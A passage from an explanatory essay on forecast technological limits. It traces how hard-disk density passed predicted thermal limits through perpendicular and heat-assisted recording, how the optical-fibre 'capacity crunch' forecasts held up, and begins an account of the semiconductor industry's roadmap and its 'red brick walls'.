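The stronger field comes from an extra layer in the disk. A longitudinal head writes with the field that leaks out of a gap between its two poles. A perpendicular disk has a thick layer under the recording layer, made of magnetically soft material, whose magnetisation readily follows any field. The field leaves a narrow pole in the head, passes straight down through the recording layer, travels along the soft layer and returns to another part of the head. The soft layer acts like a second pole that mirrors the narrow one,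 so the recording layer sits between two facing poles instead of beside a gap.

A stronger field lets designers use a material with a higher Ku. Fullerton and colleagues tested a stack of cobalt-boron and palladium layers, each only a few atoms thick, on a soft underlayer. Its anisotropy was nearly twice the maximum a longitudinal system could write, and it showed no thermal decay under conditions comparable to their longitudinal tests.

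Grains can be taller in perpendicular recording because neighbouring bits with opposite directions help hold each other in place. They stand side by side like bar magnets, with the north pole of one next to the south pole of the other. In longitudinal recording, such bits meet end to end, like magnets with their north poles together. They repel each other, which blurs the boundary between them, and a thicker film makes this worse. A grain 6 nanometres wide and 20 nanometres tall has about the same volume as a cube 9 nanometres wide, but takes up less than half the area.

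Long runs of bits that point the same way are less stable, because each bit's magnetic field opposes the magnetization of its neighbours. Miles, McKirdy and colleagues (2003) warn in *Parametric Optimization for Terabit Perpendicular Recording* that servo sectors, the permanent patterns that help the head find its track, may therefore need stricter stability criteria.

Miles and colleagues calculated whether perpendicular recording could reach one terabit per square inch. They assumed grains 6 nanometres wide and required that no more than 10 percent of them reverse in ten years. They assumed a head field of 1.75 tesla, between the 1.36 tesla given by a simple model and the 2.4 tesla given by a more optimistic one. They also accounted for the angle at which the field meets the grain, which simpler models had ignored. Tilting the field by 15 degrees makes a grain about 25 percent easier to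 reverse. They found no physical reason why perpendicular recording should stop at that density.

Manufacturers were slow to adopt perpendicular recording. In 2000 Thompson and Best judged it about as good as longitudinal recording at the densities of the day, but with different engineering problems. Density was doubling every eighteen months, so a company that stopped to solve those problems would have fallen too far behind to recover. Enthusiasts had spent millions of dollars and billions of yen on the technology and produced only "scores of Ph.D. theses and a few thousand technical papers." Thompson and Best thought it might raise the thermal limit by a factor of two to four.

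Toshiba shipped the first perpendicular drive in 2005, at about 130 gigabits per square inch. Thompson and Best had put the limit of longitudinal recording at 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch, so the switch to perpendicular recording came at roughly their estimated limit.

### Fewer grains in each bit

Engineers also learned to read bits that contained far fewer grains. At 42 gigabits per square inch, a bit contained roughly 140 grains of the size IBM used around 2001. By 2012, according to Richter and colleagues, a bit had 10 to 20. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of grains, so it fell by about 10 decibels. Better signal processing and error-correcting codes had to make up for much of that loss.

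Bits also became less elongated. According to Trantham's *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (2026), a bit at 10 gigabits per square inch measures 803 nanometres across the track and 80 along it, a ratio of 10 to 1. At one terabit per square inch, it measures 51 by 13, or 4 to 1. Thompson and Best had named 4 to 1 as the practical limit for longitudinal recording.

The 36-gigabit forecast explicitly assumed a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, so a reader in 1997 could have seen that better decoding would raise the limit, but would have found it much harder to guess by how much.

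### Getting more out of the write head

As Ku rose, write heads eventually could not produce a field strong enough to reverse the grains. Engineers therefore looked for ways to reverse them with a weaker field without making the grains less stable once written.

One solution was to build each grain from a magnetically hard part and a soft part, loosely coupled, in what are called exchange-coupled composite media. The soft part turns first and helps to turn the hard part. Richter and colleagues calculated an example in which the two parts have equal magnetic strength but only one has any anisotropy. If the coupling is rigid, the grain needs the same field as an ordinary one, but a suitably loose coupling halves that field without lowering the energy barrier that heat has to overcome. A designer can then double the anisotropy and shrink the grain. The method works best with thick layers, which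 a disk can't accommodate, so Richter and colleagues put its practical benefit at a factor of three to five.

Shingled recording also eases the demand on the head. A very narrow pole cannot produce a strong field, so the head writes a wide track and then partly overwrites it with the next one, like overlapping roof tiles. A narrower read head reads the strip that remains. But rewriting a track damages the next one, so drives group tracks into bands and rewrite large parts of a band at a time. Khan (2025) dates the first consumer drives of this kind to 2013. The gain in capacity can be modest. A current Seagate model holds 40 terabytes with conventional tracks and 44 with shingled ones, and the shingled version needs a computer that can manage it.

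Manufacturers have also tried to improve the write process electrically. Western Digital passes a current through the main pole during writing, which makes the pole switch more consistently. In microwave-assisted recording, an oscillator in the head rocks the grains' magnetization so that a weaker field can reverse it. Seagate also experimented with microwaves, according to Tom's Hardware, but publicly committed itself entirely to heat-assisted recording.

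### Heat-assisted recording

In heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), a laser briefly heats the spot on the disk where the head is about to write. The grains are made of an iron-platinum alloy with extremely high anisotropy. Reversing a grain's magnetization at room temperature takes a field well above 10 tesla, more than any conventional head can produce, and composite grains could not lower the required field enough.

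A magnetic material loses anisotropy as it gets hotter, and at its Curie temperature it stops being a permanent magnet. A tiny metal antenna in the head concentrates the laser's light on a spot tens of nanometres wide, much smaller than the light's wavelength. The light heats the spot to more than 400 °C, close to the Curie temperature of its iron-platinum grains. The grains briefly have so little anisotropy that an ordinary magnetic field from the head can set their direction. Within a few nanoseconds the spot has moved away from the laser and cooled, the anisotropy returns, and the grains keep their new direction.

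The earlier forecasts had used a single value of Ku for both storing and writing. With HAMR, the material has a high Ku while it stores data and a low Ku for the instant when the head writes. Iron-platinum has a Ku of about 7 × 10⁶ joules per cubic metre, 35 times that of the example material in the previous section, so with the same safety margin the smallest stable cube shrinks from about 11 nanometres to 3.4.

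Real disks can't use all of this advantage. Trantham, of Seagate's research division, explains that very small iron-platinum grains lose some of their magnetism and anisotropy. Their Curie temperatures also vary more, so a laser pulse that suits one grain is too weak or too strong for its neighbour. Seagate also has to bring the head even closer to the disk, which requires smoother surfaces and thinner lubricant. The read sensor has to shrink to about 14 by 16 nanometres at three terabits per square inch, and lithography limits how small manufacturers can make it.

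Seagate took much longer to bring HAMR to market than it had expected. The Register (2018) reported that November that the first drives were 13 to 25 months away, and that Seagate had already made millions of heads and considered the technology reliable. The first drives shipped in early 2024. David Rosenthal's conference report, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), says that Seagate has shipped them in quantity only since early 2025, after more than 25 years of work.

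### The slowdown

The table compares the densities with the forecast of 40 gigabits per square inch. The 2012 figure is calculated from the later density and growth rate that Lauhoff and Shahidi give. The 2026 figure comes from *Seagate Starts Shipping 44TB Mozaic 4+ HAMR Drives* on Particle.news, a news aggregator, and is less certain than the others.

| Product | Gigabits per square inch | Multiple of the forecast |
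|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal drives, 2001 | 25 | 0.6 |
| First perpendicular drive, 2005 | about 130 | 3 |
| Densest drive, 2012 | about 740 | 18 |
| Densest drive, 2025 | 2,130 | 53 |
| Seagate's 44-terabyte HAMR drive, 2026 | about 2,500 | 62 |

Disks passed the predicted limit within a few years, but growth in density then slowed. Density had increased by 60 percent a year from 1991 and by more than 100 percent a year around 2001. It grew by an average of about 36 percent a year from 2001 to 2012, according to the table. Lauhoff and Shahidi found growth of only 8.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2025, though a label on one of their charts gives about 11 percent. At 8.5 percent a year, density takes eight and a half years to double.

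Thompson and Best had forecast the slowdown well. In 2000, when products held about 10 gigabits per square inch, they expected progress to slow substantially between ten and a hundred times that density. Multiplying their limit for longitudinal recording by their factor for perpendicular recording gives a range of 200 to 800 gigabits per square inch, and growth in density slowed near the top of that range.

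Market conditions may also explain part of the slowdown. Thompson and Best attributed the rapid growth of the 1990s partly to fierce competition among drive makers and component suppliers and to IBM's decision to compete through technology instead of low-cost manufacturing. They suspected the pace was faster than a normal market would sustain. IBM has since left the business, and only three companies still make hard disks. But the slowdown began while the industry was waiting for HAMR, so the conflict between keeping bits stable and being able to write them must have contributed.

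The industry did not expect such a long slowdown. In the mid-2010s the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium (ASTC), through which companies coordinated research on future drives, published a roadmap. CDRinfo reports that the consortium expected HAMR by 2017, which would raise growth to 30 percent a year, and bit-patterned media, with one magnetic island per bit, in about 2021. Drives would combine these technologies with shingled tracks or two-dimensional recording, an extension of shingling. The consortium expected density to rise from 0.86 terabits per square inch to as much as 10 by 2025, which Computerworld said would allow 100-terabyte drives.

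Density in 2025 was less than a quarter of the highest figure on the roadmap. HAMR arrived about seven years late, and nobody sells drives with bit-patterned media. No physical limit ruled out 10 terabits, but the ASTC's members had to invent several difficult manufacturing processes on schedule. They were about as wrong about ten years of progress as Charap and colleagues had been about the limit in the first years after their forecast.

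### Disks in 2026

In March, Seagate (2026) announced that it was shipping large volumes of ten-disk HAMR drives, which hold up to 44 terabytes, to two large cloud companies. By July, HAMR made up 40 percent of the company's shipments of nearline drives, the high-capacity type used in data centres, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Seagate plans to have customers start testing its 50-terabyte drives at the end of 2027 and to ship them in 2028. In October, its managers said that the step from 4 to 5 terabytes per disk was going better than they had expected, according to 鲍's *希捷电话会* (2026).

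Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* describes perpendicular drives that, without a laser, hold 30 terabytes with conventional tracks and 40 with shingled ones. The company thinks it can reach 60 the same way. More disks per drive may account for some of this, because Western Digital also sells an eleven-disk design. It still plans to begin volume shipments of HAMR drives in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*. Toshiba is further behind. Shilov's *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom* (2026) reported in October that the company's 30-terabyte class was still on the way.

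The 100-terabyte drive that the ASTC had expected by 2025 is now due in the early 2030s. Seagate expects 10-terabyte disks in 2032, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*. If a 4.4-terabyte disk needs 2.5 terabits per square inch, a 10-terabyte disk needs about 5.7, which is little more than half the density on the old roadmap. Seagate has demonstrated up to 7 terabytes per disk in the laboratory. Rosenthal thinks the company can overcome major technical problems but may need longer than it projects, and its record with HAMR supports him.

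### One grain per bit

Disks with randomly placed iron-platinum grains will start to reach their limits around 2030, at 80 to 100 terabytes per drive, according to Tom's Hardware's *WD's new HDMR tech to enable record-breaking 100TB+ drives*. The planned successor is heated-dot recording, which combines HAMR with bit-patterned media. It stores each bit on a single magnetic island in a fixed position, so a bit no longer needs many grains to average out a ragged boundary. Seagate expects this method to reach about 8 terabits per square inch or more.

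Richter and colleagues calculated an upper bound for such a system. They looked at the moment of writing, because heat can reverse a grain even while the head's field is acting on it. If E is the energy with which the field holds the grain in the intended direction, the probability of a wrong result is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(2E/kT))

In conventional recording, a field strong enough to reverse a stable grain gives an E of about 120 kT, so the chance of an error is negligible, at around 10⁻¹⁰⁴. Any technique that lets the same field write a smaller grain lowers E, because a smaller grain has less magnetism for the field to act on. Heating lowers the ratio of E to kT further, because the grain's magnetism weakens near the Curie temperature and kT rises. About two bits in a billion are written wrongly at an E of 10 kT, and one in a hundred at 2.3 kT.

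If a drive can correct one wrong bit in a hundred, the maximum density is about 20 terabits per square inch, or one bit in a square 5.7 nanometres wide. That is 500 times the old 40-gigabit forecast and eight times the density of Seagate's 2026 drive. The real maximum is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the head acts on each grain long enough for the grain's magnetisation to settle. Raising Ku would not help here as it did against thermal decay, because writing would also require more assistance.

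The bound still depends on a design that stores at most one bit per grain. Trantham lists recording with three or more levels as a possible way to reach 10 terabytes or more per disk. That would need several magnetic layers and new ways to write and read them.

Manufacturing is the more immediate obstacle. Thompson and Best wrote in 2000 that patterning every disk by lithography was too expensive, and that nobody had yet shown how to copy the pattern cheaply from a master. Trantham still lists a low-cost process as needing innovation. Recording researchers surveyed by TMRC (2025), the field's main conference, remained pessimistic about bit-patterned and heated-dot recording.

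## The predicted capacity limit of optical fibre

Optical fibres carry most long-distance data as infrared light in a core of very pure glass. Communications of the ACM reported in 2016 that the data rate of a single fibre had grown ten-million-fold since the 1970s. By then, researchers had been warning for several years of a "capacity crunch", in which traffic would exceed what the fibres could carry, and a British newspaper had reported that the country might have to ration the internet. Britain never rationed it, but the physical limit behind the warnings has held up much better than those predicted for lithography and disks.

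### What determines capacity

The capacity of an optical link, in bits per second, is

C = paths × B × 2 × log₂(1 + SNR)

A path is a separate route for the light. It can be a whole fibre, one of several cores inside a fibre, or one of several modes, the different patterns in which light can travel along the same core. B is the bandwidth, the range of light frequencies in use. The factor of 2 is there because light can vibrate in two directions at right angles to each other, called polarisations, and each can carry its own data.

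Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved in 1948 that a channel with random noise can carry at most log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second without errors in each hertz of bandwidth, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This limit holds however engineers encode the data. The number of bits per second that a system carries in each hertz is its spectral efficiency.

Most of the noise comes from amplifiers. Light in ordinary fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so only 2.5 percent of it is left after 80 kilometres and an amplifier has to restore the signal. The usual amplifier is a length of fibre containing erbium, which boosts all light within a certain band but also adds random light.

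Suppose that the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise, a ratio of 20 decibels. Each polarisation can then carry log₂(101), or 6.66, bits per second per hertz. Over 4.8 terahertz, roughly the main band of an erbium amplifier, one path carries

4.8 × 2 × 6.66 ≈ 64 terabits per second

A second fibre would double this capacity, and so would doubling the bandwidth at the same SNR. Doubling the capacity by improving only the SNR would require raising it from 100 to about 10,200.

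### Why more power stops helping

In a copper wire, engineers can raise the signal-to-noise ratio by sending a stronger signal. In glass fibre this works only up to a point, because the refractive index of glass rises slightly with the intensity of the light. Through this Kerr effect, a strong signal changes its own speed and the speed of neighbouring signals.

*New optical fibres for high-capacity optical communications* (Richardson, 2016) gives typical values for a 2,000-kilometre link. With those values, a one-milliwatt signal changes the refractive index by less than a trillionth, but the effect accumulates, and by the end of the link the signal's waves are about 40 degrees out of step. Modern systems store data partly in the timing, or phase, of the waves. The simplest use four phases 90 degrees apart, so an error of 45 degrees is enough to confuse one with the next. A receiver could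 subtract a constant shift, but this one fluctuates with the data on every wavelength in the fibre.

Mitra and Stark, in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* (2001), worked out what this does to capacity. They treated the distortion from other wavelengths as extra noise, which grows with the cube of the signal power. In simplified form, with P for the signal power, N for the amplifier noise and η for the strength of the distortion,

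SNR = P / (N + ηP³)

At low power, amplifier noise is much stronger than the distortion, so raising the power improves the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The SNR is highest when the distortion is half as strong as the amplifier noise. Doubling the power beyond that point doubles the signal but multiplies the distortion by eight, and the SNR falls by 40 percent. Capacity therefore rises with power, peaks and then declines.

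Making fibre much less nonlinear moves the peak surprisingly little. η is proportional to the square of the fibre's nonlinearity, and the best SNR is proportional to the inverse cube root of η. A fibre a thousand times less nonlinear would therefore raise the best SNR only a hundredfold, which adds 6.6 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation. Richardson calculated that such a fibre, even with half the usual loss, would improve spectral efficiency by a factor of three or four at most.

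In 2001, fibre systems were still far from the limit. Mitra and Stark put the peak at several bits per second per hertz, while the systems of the day switched the light on and off and could not exceed one. Systems were getting closer to the limit by 2010, when Essiambre and colleagues published *Capacity Limits of Optical Fiber Networks*, a long study of the same limit for more advanced ways of encoding data.

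### An estimate for particular methods

Engineers call this peak the nonlinear Shannon limit, although Mitra and Stark calculated only a lower bound, a rate that a system can at least reach. *Maximizing the optical network capacity* (Bayvel, Maher and colleagues, 2016) explains that the true capacity may be higher because the distortion, unlike noise, follows from a known equation. A receiver with access to every signal in the fibre could in principle undo most of it. Receivers usually don't have that access, because wavelengths join and leave at junctions along the way, and processing them all would take too much computing.

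Better methods raise the estimate. *New Bounds on the Capacity of Fiber-Optics Communications* (2013) raised it by about 0.7 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation, because the distortion changes slowly enough for a receiver to track part of it. Bayvel and colleagues studied digital backpropagation, in which a computer simulates the light's journey in reverse. Applied to many wavelengths at once, it can double the distance a signal travels or, at a fixed distance, add roughly one bit per second per hertz in each polarisation. It can't remove all the distortion, because the signal also mixes with random light from the amplifiers.

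Kramer, Yousefi and Kschischang (2015) proved the first upper bound in *Upper Bound on the Capacity of a Cascade*. In a standard model of the fibre, the Kerr effect cannot raise the spectral efficiency above Shannon's log₂(1 + SNR), where the only noise comes from the amplifiers. This bound keeps rising with signal power. The true capacity lies between this bound and the lower one, and specialists have disagreed about whether it declines at high power. Mitra and Stark argued that it would decline even if one receiver handled all the data, while Ellis (2012), in *The nonlinear Shannon limit and the need for new fibres*, cites work in which it keeps rising if the receiver can compensate for all the distortion. Kramer and colleagues add that "bandwidth" is hard to define because a signal's spectrum can change along the fibre.

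The random arrival of photons sets a firmer limit, because it would cause noise in an ordinary receiver even if the fibre and amplifiers were perfect. In *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015) calculated how much power a single path would then need. Sending a petabit (1,000 terabits) per second over 15 terahertz of bandwidth would take about 100 kilowatts, but a few tens of watts destroys a fibre. Over 50 terahertz, roughly all the bandwidth that glass transmits well, it would take only 10 milliwatts. Sending ten petabits per second over the same 50 terahertz would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ watts, about a twentieth of the sun's output. Lavery and colleagues concluded that the practical maximum for one path in glass is about one petabit per second.

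### The forecast of a capacity crunch

Andrew Chraplyvy of Bell Labs popularised the phrase "capacity crunch" in a plenary talk in Vienna, *The coming capacity crunch* (2009). Capacity per fibre had grown a hundredfold every ten years and had reached 32 terabits per second in the laboratory. Chraplyvy said the end of this growth could be in sight, but gave no date in the published abstract. The industry had been slow to worry. According to *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, the systems operators installed in the early 2000s could each carry roughly the whole network's traffic, and they were only then filling up.

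Any predicted date for reaching the limit depended on how fast traffic would grow. *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (2010) put growth at close to 60 percent a year over the previous decade. Peter Winzer of Bell Labs gave the most explicit dates, in *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015). Systems on sale in 2013 could carry almost 20 terabits per second over 1,000 kilometres. Winzer expected leading operators to want more than 75 terabits per second over the same distance by 2021 if traffic grew by 20 percent a year, by 2018 at 30 percent and by 2016 at 60 percent. He wrote that the nonlinear Shannon limit made systems with that capacity and reach fundamentally impossible to build.

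The Royal Society held a meeting on the capacity crunch in London in May 2015. Beforehand, one of the organisers, Andrew Ellis of Aston University, said that fibres could reach their limit within eight years and that some form of rationing or charging was likely (*Britain may be forced to ration the internet, expert warns*, The Independent). Andrew Lord of BT said that a new cable would fill up within a year or two. When Ellis repeated the warning that September, ISPreview's *Danger Will Robinson* (2015) objected that such forecasts usually assume the industry won't adapt.

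The organisers were more careful in their own summary, *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* (Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues, 2016). They called the crunch certain but its timing a matter for speculation. They assumed that demand would keep growing by 40 percent a year. Once single fibres were full, they wrote, operators could still install more cables, but they worried that this would end the steady fall in cost and energy per bit.

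### More bits in each hertz

The first solution, coherent detection, was already on the market when most of these warnings appeared. Older systems represented a bit by the presence or absence of light. A coherent receiver measures the phase and amplitude of the light wave in both polarisations, so a link can carry four streams of data instead of one, and each stream can use more than two levels.

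Researchers studied coherent detection heavily in the 1980s but dropped it when erbium amplifiers arrived. It returned in the 2000s because chips had become fast enough to process the received wave digitally. By about 2010 operators were installing systems that carried 100 gigabits per second on each wavelength, and the 2013 systems carried 200 in a slot 50 gigahertz wide. That is 4 bits per second per hertz, four times the maximum for on-off signalling in one polarisation.

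Spectral efficiency had little room left to grow. Raising it from 4 to 8 bits per second per hertz at a given distance takes about five times the SNR, and raising it from 8 to 16 takes a further seventeenfold increase. Researchers at Tohoku University had reached 15.3 in the laboratory by 2015, but with a single wavelength over 150 kilometres. The records over transoceanic distances were 5 to 6. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* describes the latest commercial equipment as performing close to the nonlinear Shannon limit.

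### More bandwidth

Glass transmits light well across a range of about 50 terahertz, but in 2016 commercial systems used only the 5 terahertz of the main erbium band. Adding a second erbium band would have doubled that, but Richardson noted that operators showed little interest in it. Other bands needed different amplifiers, such as fibre containing bismuth, which was hard to make consistently. Richardson estimated the potential gain from new amplifiers and fibres at five to ten times, but called the practical challenges enormous.

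Researchers have since overcome many of those challenges in the laboratory. In November 2025, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) announced a transmission rate of 430 terabits per second in a fibre that complies with existing standards. This type of fibre carries a single mode in the usual bands but several at shorter wavelengths, which let the researchers triple the capacity of one band (NICT, 2025).

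NICT (2026) later announced that it had reached 450 terabits per second with University College London and other partners, using 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth in an old fibre under London. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) gives the link's length as 39 kilometres. A longer-distance experiment, *133-Tbps 1040-km (13×80 km) Lumped-Amplified Transmission Over 22 THz in S-to-U-Band* (2025), used about half that bandwidth. The table compares both results with the 2012 record, and its last column counts both polarisations.

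| Experiment | Distance | Bandwidth | Terabits per second | Bits per second per hertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 record | 240 km | 11.2 THz | 102.3 | 9.1 |
| Long-distance experiment, 2025 | 1,040 km | 22.05 THz | 133 | 6.0 |
| London, 2026 | 39 km | 42.4 THz | 450 | 10.6 |

From 2012 to 2026, the capacity of the record link rose by a factor of 4.4. Bandwidth rose by a factor of 3.8 and spectral efficiency by a factor of less than 1.2, even though the London link was only a sixth as long and high efficiency is easier to achieve over shorter distances. The 2026 figure also depends on the assumption of near-ideal error correction.

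The 2025 experiment also shows that Winzer's forecast was right for the 5 terahertz of bandwidth he had in mind. The experiment carried far more than the 75 terabits per second over 1,000 kilometres of ordinary fibre that he had called impossible, but it used 22 terahertz. Carrying 75 terabits per second in 5 terahertz would take 15 bits per second per hertz, two and a half times what the experiment achieved. Winzer knew that wider bands could raise capacity about fivefold and described them as a stopgap.

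### More paths

Adding paths is called space-division multiplexing, and its simplest form is to use more fibres. Companies installed far more fibre than they needed during the boom around 2000, and in 2016 Geoff Bennett of the equipment maker Infinera told Communications of the ACM that plenty of it was still unused. To use a spare fibre, an operator has to add transmitters, receivers and an amplifier about every 80 kilometres. Bennett described this as cheap and reliable, and called laying new fibre the last resort.

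Parallel fibres also use power efficiently, because capacity grows only with the logarithm of the SNR. If the signal power from one fibre with an SNR of 100 is spread equally over four, each has an SNR of 25. Each then carries 4.7 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation instead of 6.66, but the four together carry 18.8, almost three times as much as the single fibre. This helps most in undersea cables, whose amplifiers get their electricity from the shore. The lower power in each fibre also keeps the signals well below the point where the Kerr effect matters.

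But a second identical system costs as much as the first and uses as much energy, so the cost per bit stays the same. Ellis told Communications of the ACM that each earlier generation of equipment had quadrupled performance while only doubling energy use.

Researchers have tried to make parallel paths cheaper by putting several cores into one fibre, or several modes into one core. If light leaks between them, the receiver can separate the signals digitally, much as a phone network does with several antennas. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) reports 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 kilometres, through a fibre of standard diameter with 19 cores. Each core carried about 54 terabits per second, which is ordinary for a single path. *Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports 25.24 petabits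 per second through 19 ring-shaped cores, each carrying several modes. This is 56 times the capacity of the London link, in less than a third of the bandwidth.

Multicore fibre has also been tested outside the laboratory. *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission over Field-Installed 12-Coupled-Core Fiber Cable* (2025) describes a test over 1,017 kilometres of installed cable that carried 389.3 terabits per second, or about 32 per core.

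Multicore fibre, together with the new connectors and splices it needs, still has to be cheaper than a bundle of ordinary fibres. Winzer thought operators would replace their fibre only for an advantage as large as fibre's over copper, which was a hundred times more traffic in a cable a tenth as thick.

### Hollow-core fibre

Ellis and colleagues thought a new fibre might change the economics if it had very low nonlinearity and lost no more light than conventional glass fibre. The candidate was hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air. In 2016 its loss was still about ten times that of ordinary fibre, and Richardson placed the type being studied at the time in "the dim and distant future".

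A different design, in which very thin glass membranes around the hollow core keep the light in, improved quickly. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) lists losses falling from 0.65 decibels per kilometre in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022 and less than 0.1 in 2025. The best solid glass fibre loses 0.1397, according to *Design of Angular-offset Interstitial-Tube-Assisted Hollow-Core Fibers with Ultrahigh Mode Purity* (2026). Physics World gives the 2025 figure as 0.091 and reports that the new fibre loses no more than 0.14 across 54 terahertz. TechSpot reports that the Chinese manufacturer YOFC has since reached 0.040 in the laboratory and stays below 0.1 in commercial production.

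At a loss of 0.091 decibels per kilometre, 19 percent of the light is left after 80 kilometres, compared with 2.5 percent in ordinary fibre. Francesco Poletti, who co-invented the design, told Tom's Hardware that operators could leave out one in every two or three amplifier sites. In a field trial in June 2026, YOFC and China Telecom sent 51.3 terabits per second over 206.5 kilometres without an amplifier along the way. *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (2026) reports a total of 850 terabits per second over a hollow-core link, counting both directions.

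Hollow-core fibre is the one answer that changes the material itself, but so far it has added little to the capacity of working networks. Microsoft's network used about 1,200 kilometres of it in 2025, and the company had announced plans in 2024 to install 15,000 kilometres within two years. One of its main attractions is speed, because light travels faster in air than in glass. Amazon's cloud division reports delays 30 percent shorter and wants more of the fibre than suppliers can make. Joining it to ordinary fibre in the field still loses 0.5 to 2 decibels of signal, as much as is lost over 5 to 20 kilometres of hollow-core fibre at 0.1 decibels per kilometre.

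### Why the shortage did not arrive

Ellis had expected fibres to be full by 2023, but the internet kept working, and none of the record-breaking methods had spread widely enough by then to explain why. In September 2026, *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* still described transoceanic systems as carrying several terabits per second per fibre pair, with the Shannon limit of ordinary fibre within reach. The predicted limit on spectral efficiency has therefore roughly held, and operators have increased total capacity mainly by using more fibres and, to a lesser extent, more bandwidth.

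Slower growth in traffic probably gave them more time. The early warnings followed a decade of growth near 60 percent a year, at which traffic increases tenfold in about five years. Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* later reported a common view that growth was about 30 percent, at which a tenfold increase takes almost nine years. Growth varied widely between companies, however. In Gazettabyte's *SDM and MIMO*, Winzer put it at 20 to 30 percent for established telephone companies, which had plenty of fibre, and at 80 to 100 percent for the largest web companies. He thought the crunch was no problem at all for the telephone companies.

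It is hard to say how much slower growth and spare fibre each contributed, because no single figure covers private networks. But neither required new physics, and the people who forecast the crunch had themselves named extra fibres as the fallback. They were mostly right about the limit of a single fibre but wrong about how soon it would affect users. In a 2009 interview with Gazettabyte, Bayvel asked whether the problem was a capacity crunch or a cost crunch.

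The cost problem remains, because operators can't halve the price of a bit by buying a second copy of the same system. Nokia calculates that if capacity keeps growing by 40 percent a year, a single fibre will have to carry more than 40 petabits per second in 25 years. Lavery and colleagues estimate that each path can carry one petabit per second, so a glass fibre would need at least 40 cores or modes, each using almost all the bandwidth that glass transmits.

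## The chip industry's roadmap and its "red brick walls"

Individual researchers made most of the forecasts about disks and fibres, but chipmakers also forecast their limits together. From 1992 to 2016, engineers from competing companies met regularly to agree on what chips would require over the next 15 years. In their tables, they marked in red every requirement that nobody knew how to meet in a factory, and people called a run of red cells a "red brick wall". Engineers got past several of these walls, and the people who led the roadmap think the roadmap helped.

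### How rivals came to share a timetable

American chipmakers began pooling their research because they were losing ground to Japan. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* recounts that their trade association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982 to fund graduate-level research at North American universities. SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers and the US government, followed in 1987. It worked on manufacturing and paid equipment suppliers to improve their machines.

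SEMATECH's planners drew up the industry's first technology roadmaps at workshops in 1987 and 1988. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), an account by two SEMATECH managers, reports that the lithography group considered X-rays for printing 0.35-micrometre features. The group didn't plan for the 365-nanometre light that factories eventually used, which the industry didn't settle on until 1994.

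The national roadmap grew out of a government committee's plan to speed up chip technology by about one generation by 2000. Engineers thought this was possible, but companies doubted it would pay. The committee then asked the trade association to take over, and Gordon Moore chaired the group responsible. In November 1992 about 200 people met in Texas for three days and set out what five generations of chips would need, up to 2007. Robert Doering later told the National Academies that this first edition was a "pretty rushed job".

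New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) came out in 1999. By 2001 it had 839 contributors. Just over half worked for chipmakers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes.

### What a red cell meant

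Each column of a roadmap table stood for a year and each row for a requirement. In the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), for example, the column for 2003 gives a half-pitch of 100 nanometres for memory chips and a gate length of 45 nanometres for processors. A central committee set the headline numbers, such as the half-pitch of memory chips, largely by extending the industry's past trend. Working groups then calculated what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve. If the committee brought a headline number forward by a year, the requirements that depended on it moved forward too.

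A white cell meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, a yellow cell that they knew of a solution, and a red cell that they knew of none they could manufacture. The 2001 edition explained that the industry would probably reach some red values eventually, perhaps late, though nobody had much confidence in any of the current proposals. It said the industry would never reach others, because progress would stop or because somebody would find a workaround that made the number irrelevant. A red brick wall was therefore a forecast that the trend might end there unless researchers made a breakthrough.

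Who worked on a red cell depended partly on how far ahead it lay. Kyu divides the 15 years into five three-year generations. Companies were expected to pay for their own work on the first two. The whole industry was to test alternatives for the third and fourth before anyone invested heavily in one. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the search for ideas for the fifth.

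SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set priorities for chip research, according to Spencer and Seidel. Suppliers could look up when chipmakers would want a new machine or material, which was valuable because a new exposure machine takes years to develop. The editors listed possible solutions only as examples, to avoid discouraging other ideas.

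### The 100-nanometre wall

In 1999 the roadmap's contributors warned that the industry lacked many of the solutions it would need at a half-pitch of 100 nanometres. They thought this "100 nm wall" could block further shrinking by 2005. In the next edition they brought the date forward to 2003.

The wall came closer because the contributors had tied it to a size that chipmakers were approaching faster than planned. In 1994 the industry expected to reach 100 nanometres in 2007, but the 2001 edition gave the date as 2003.

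One of the most serious problems was the thin layer of oxide under the transistor's gate.

### Why the gate oxide leaked

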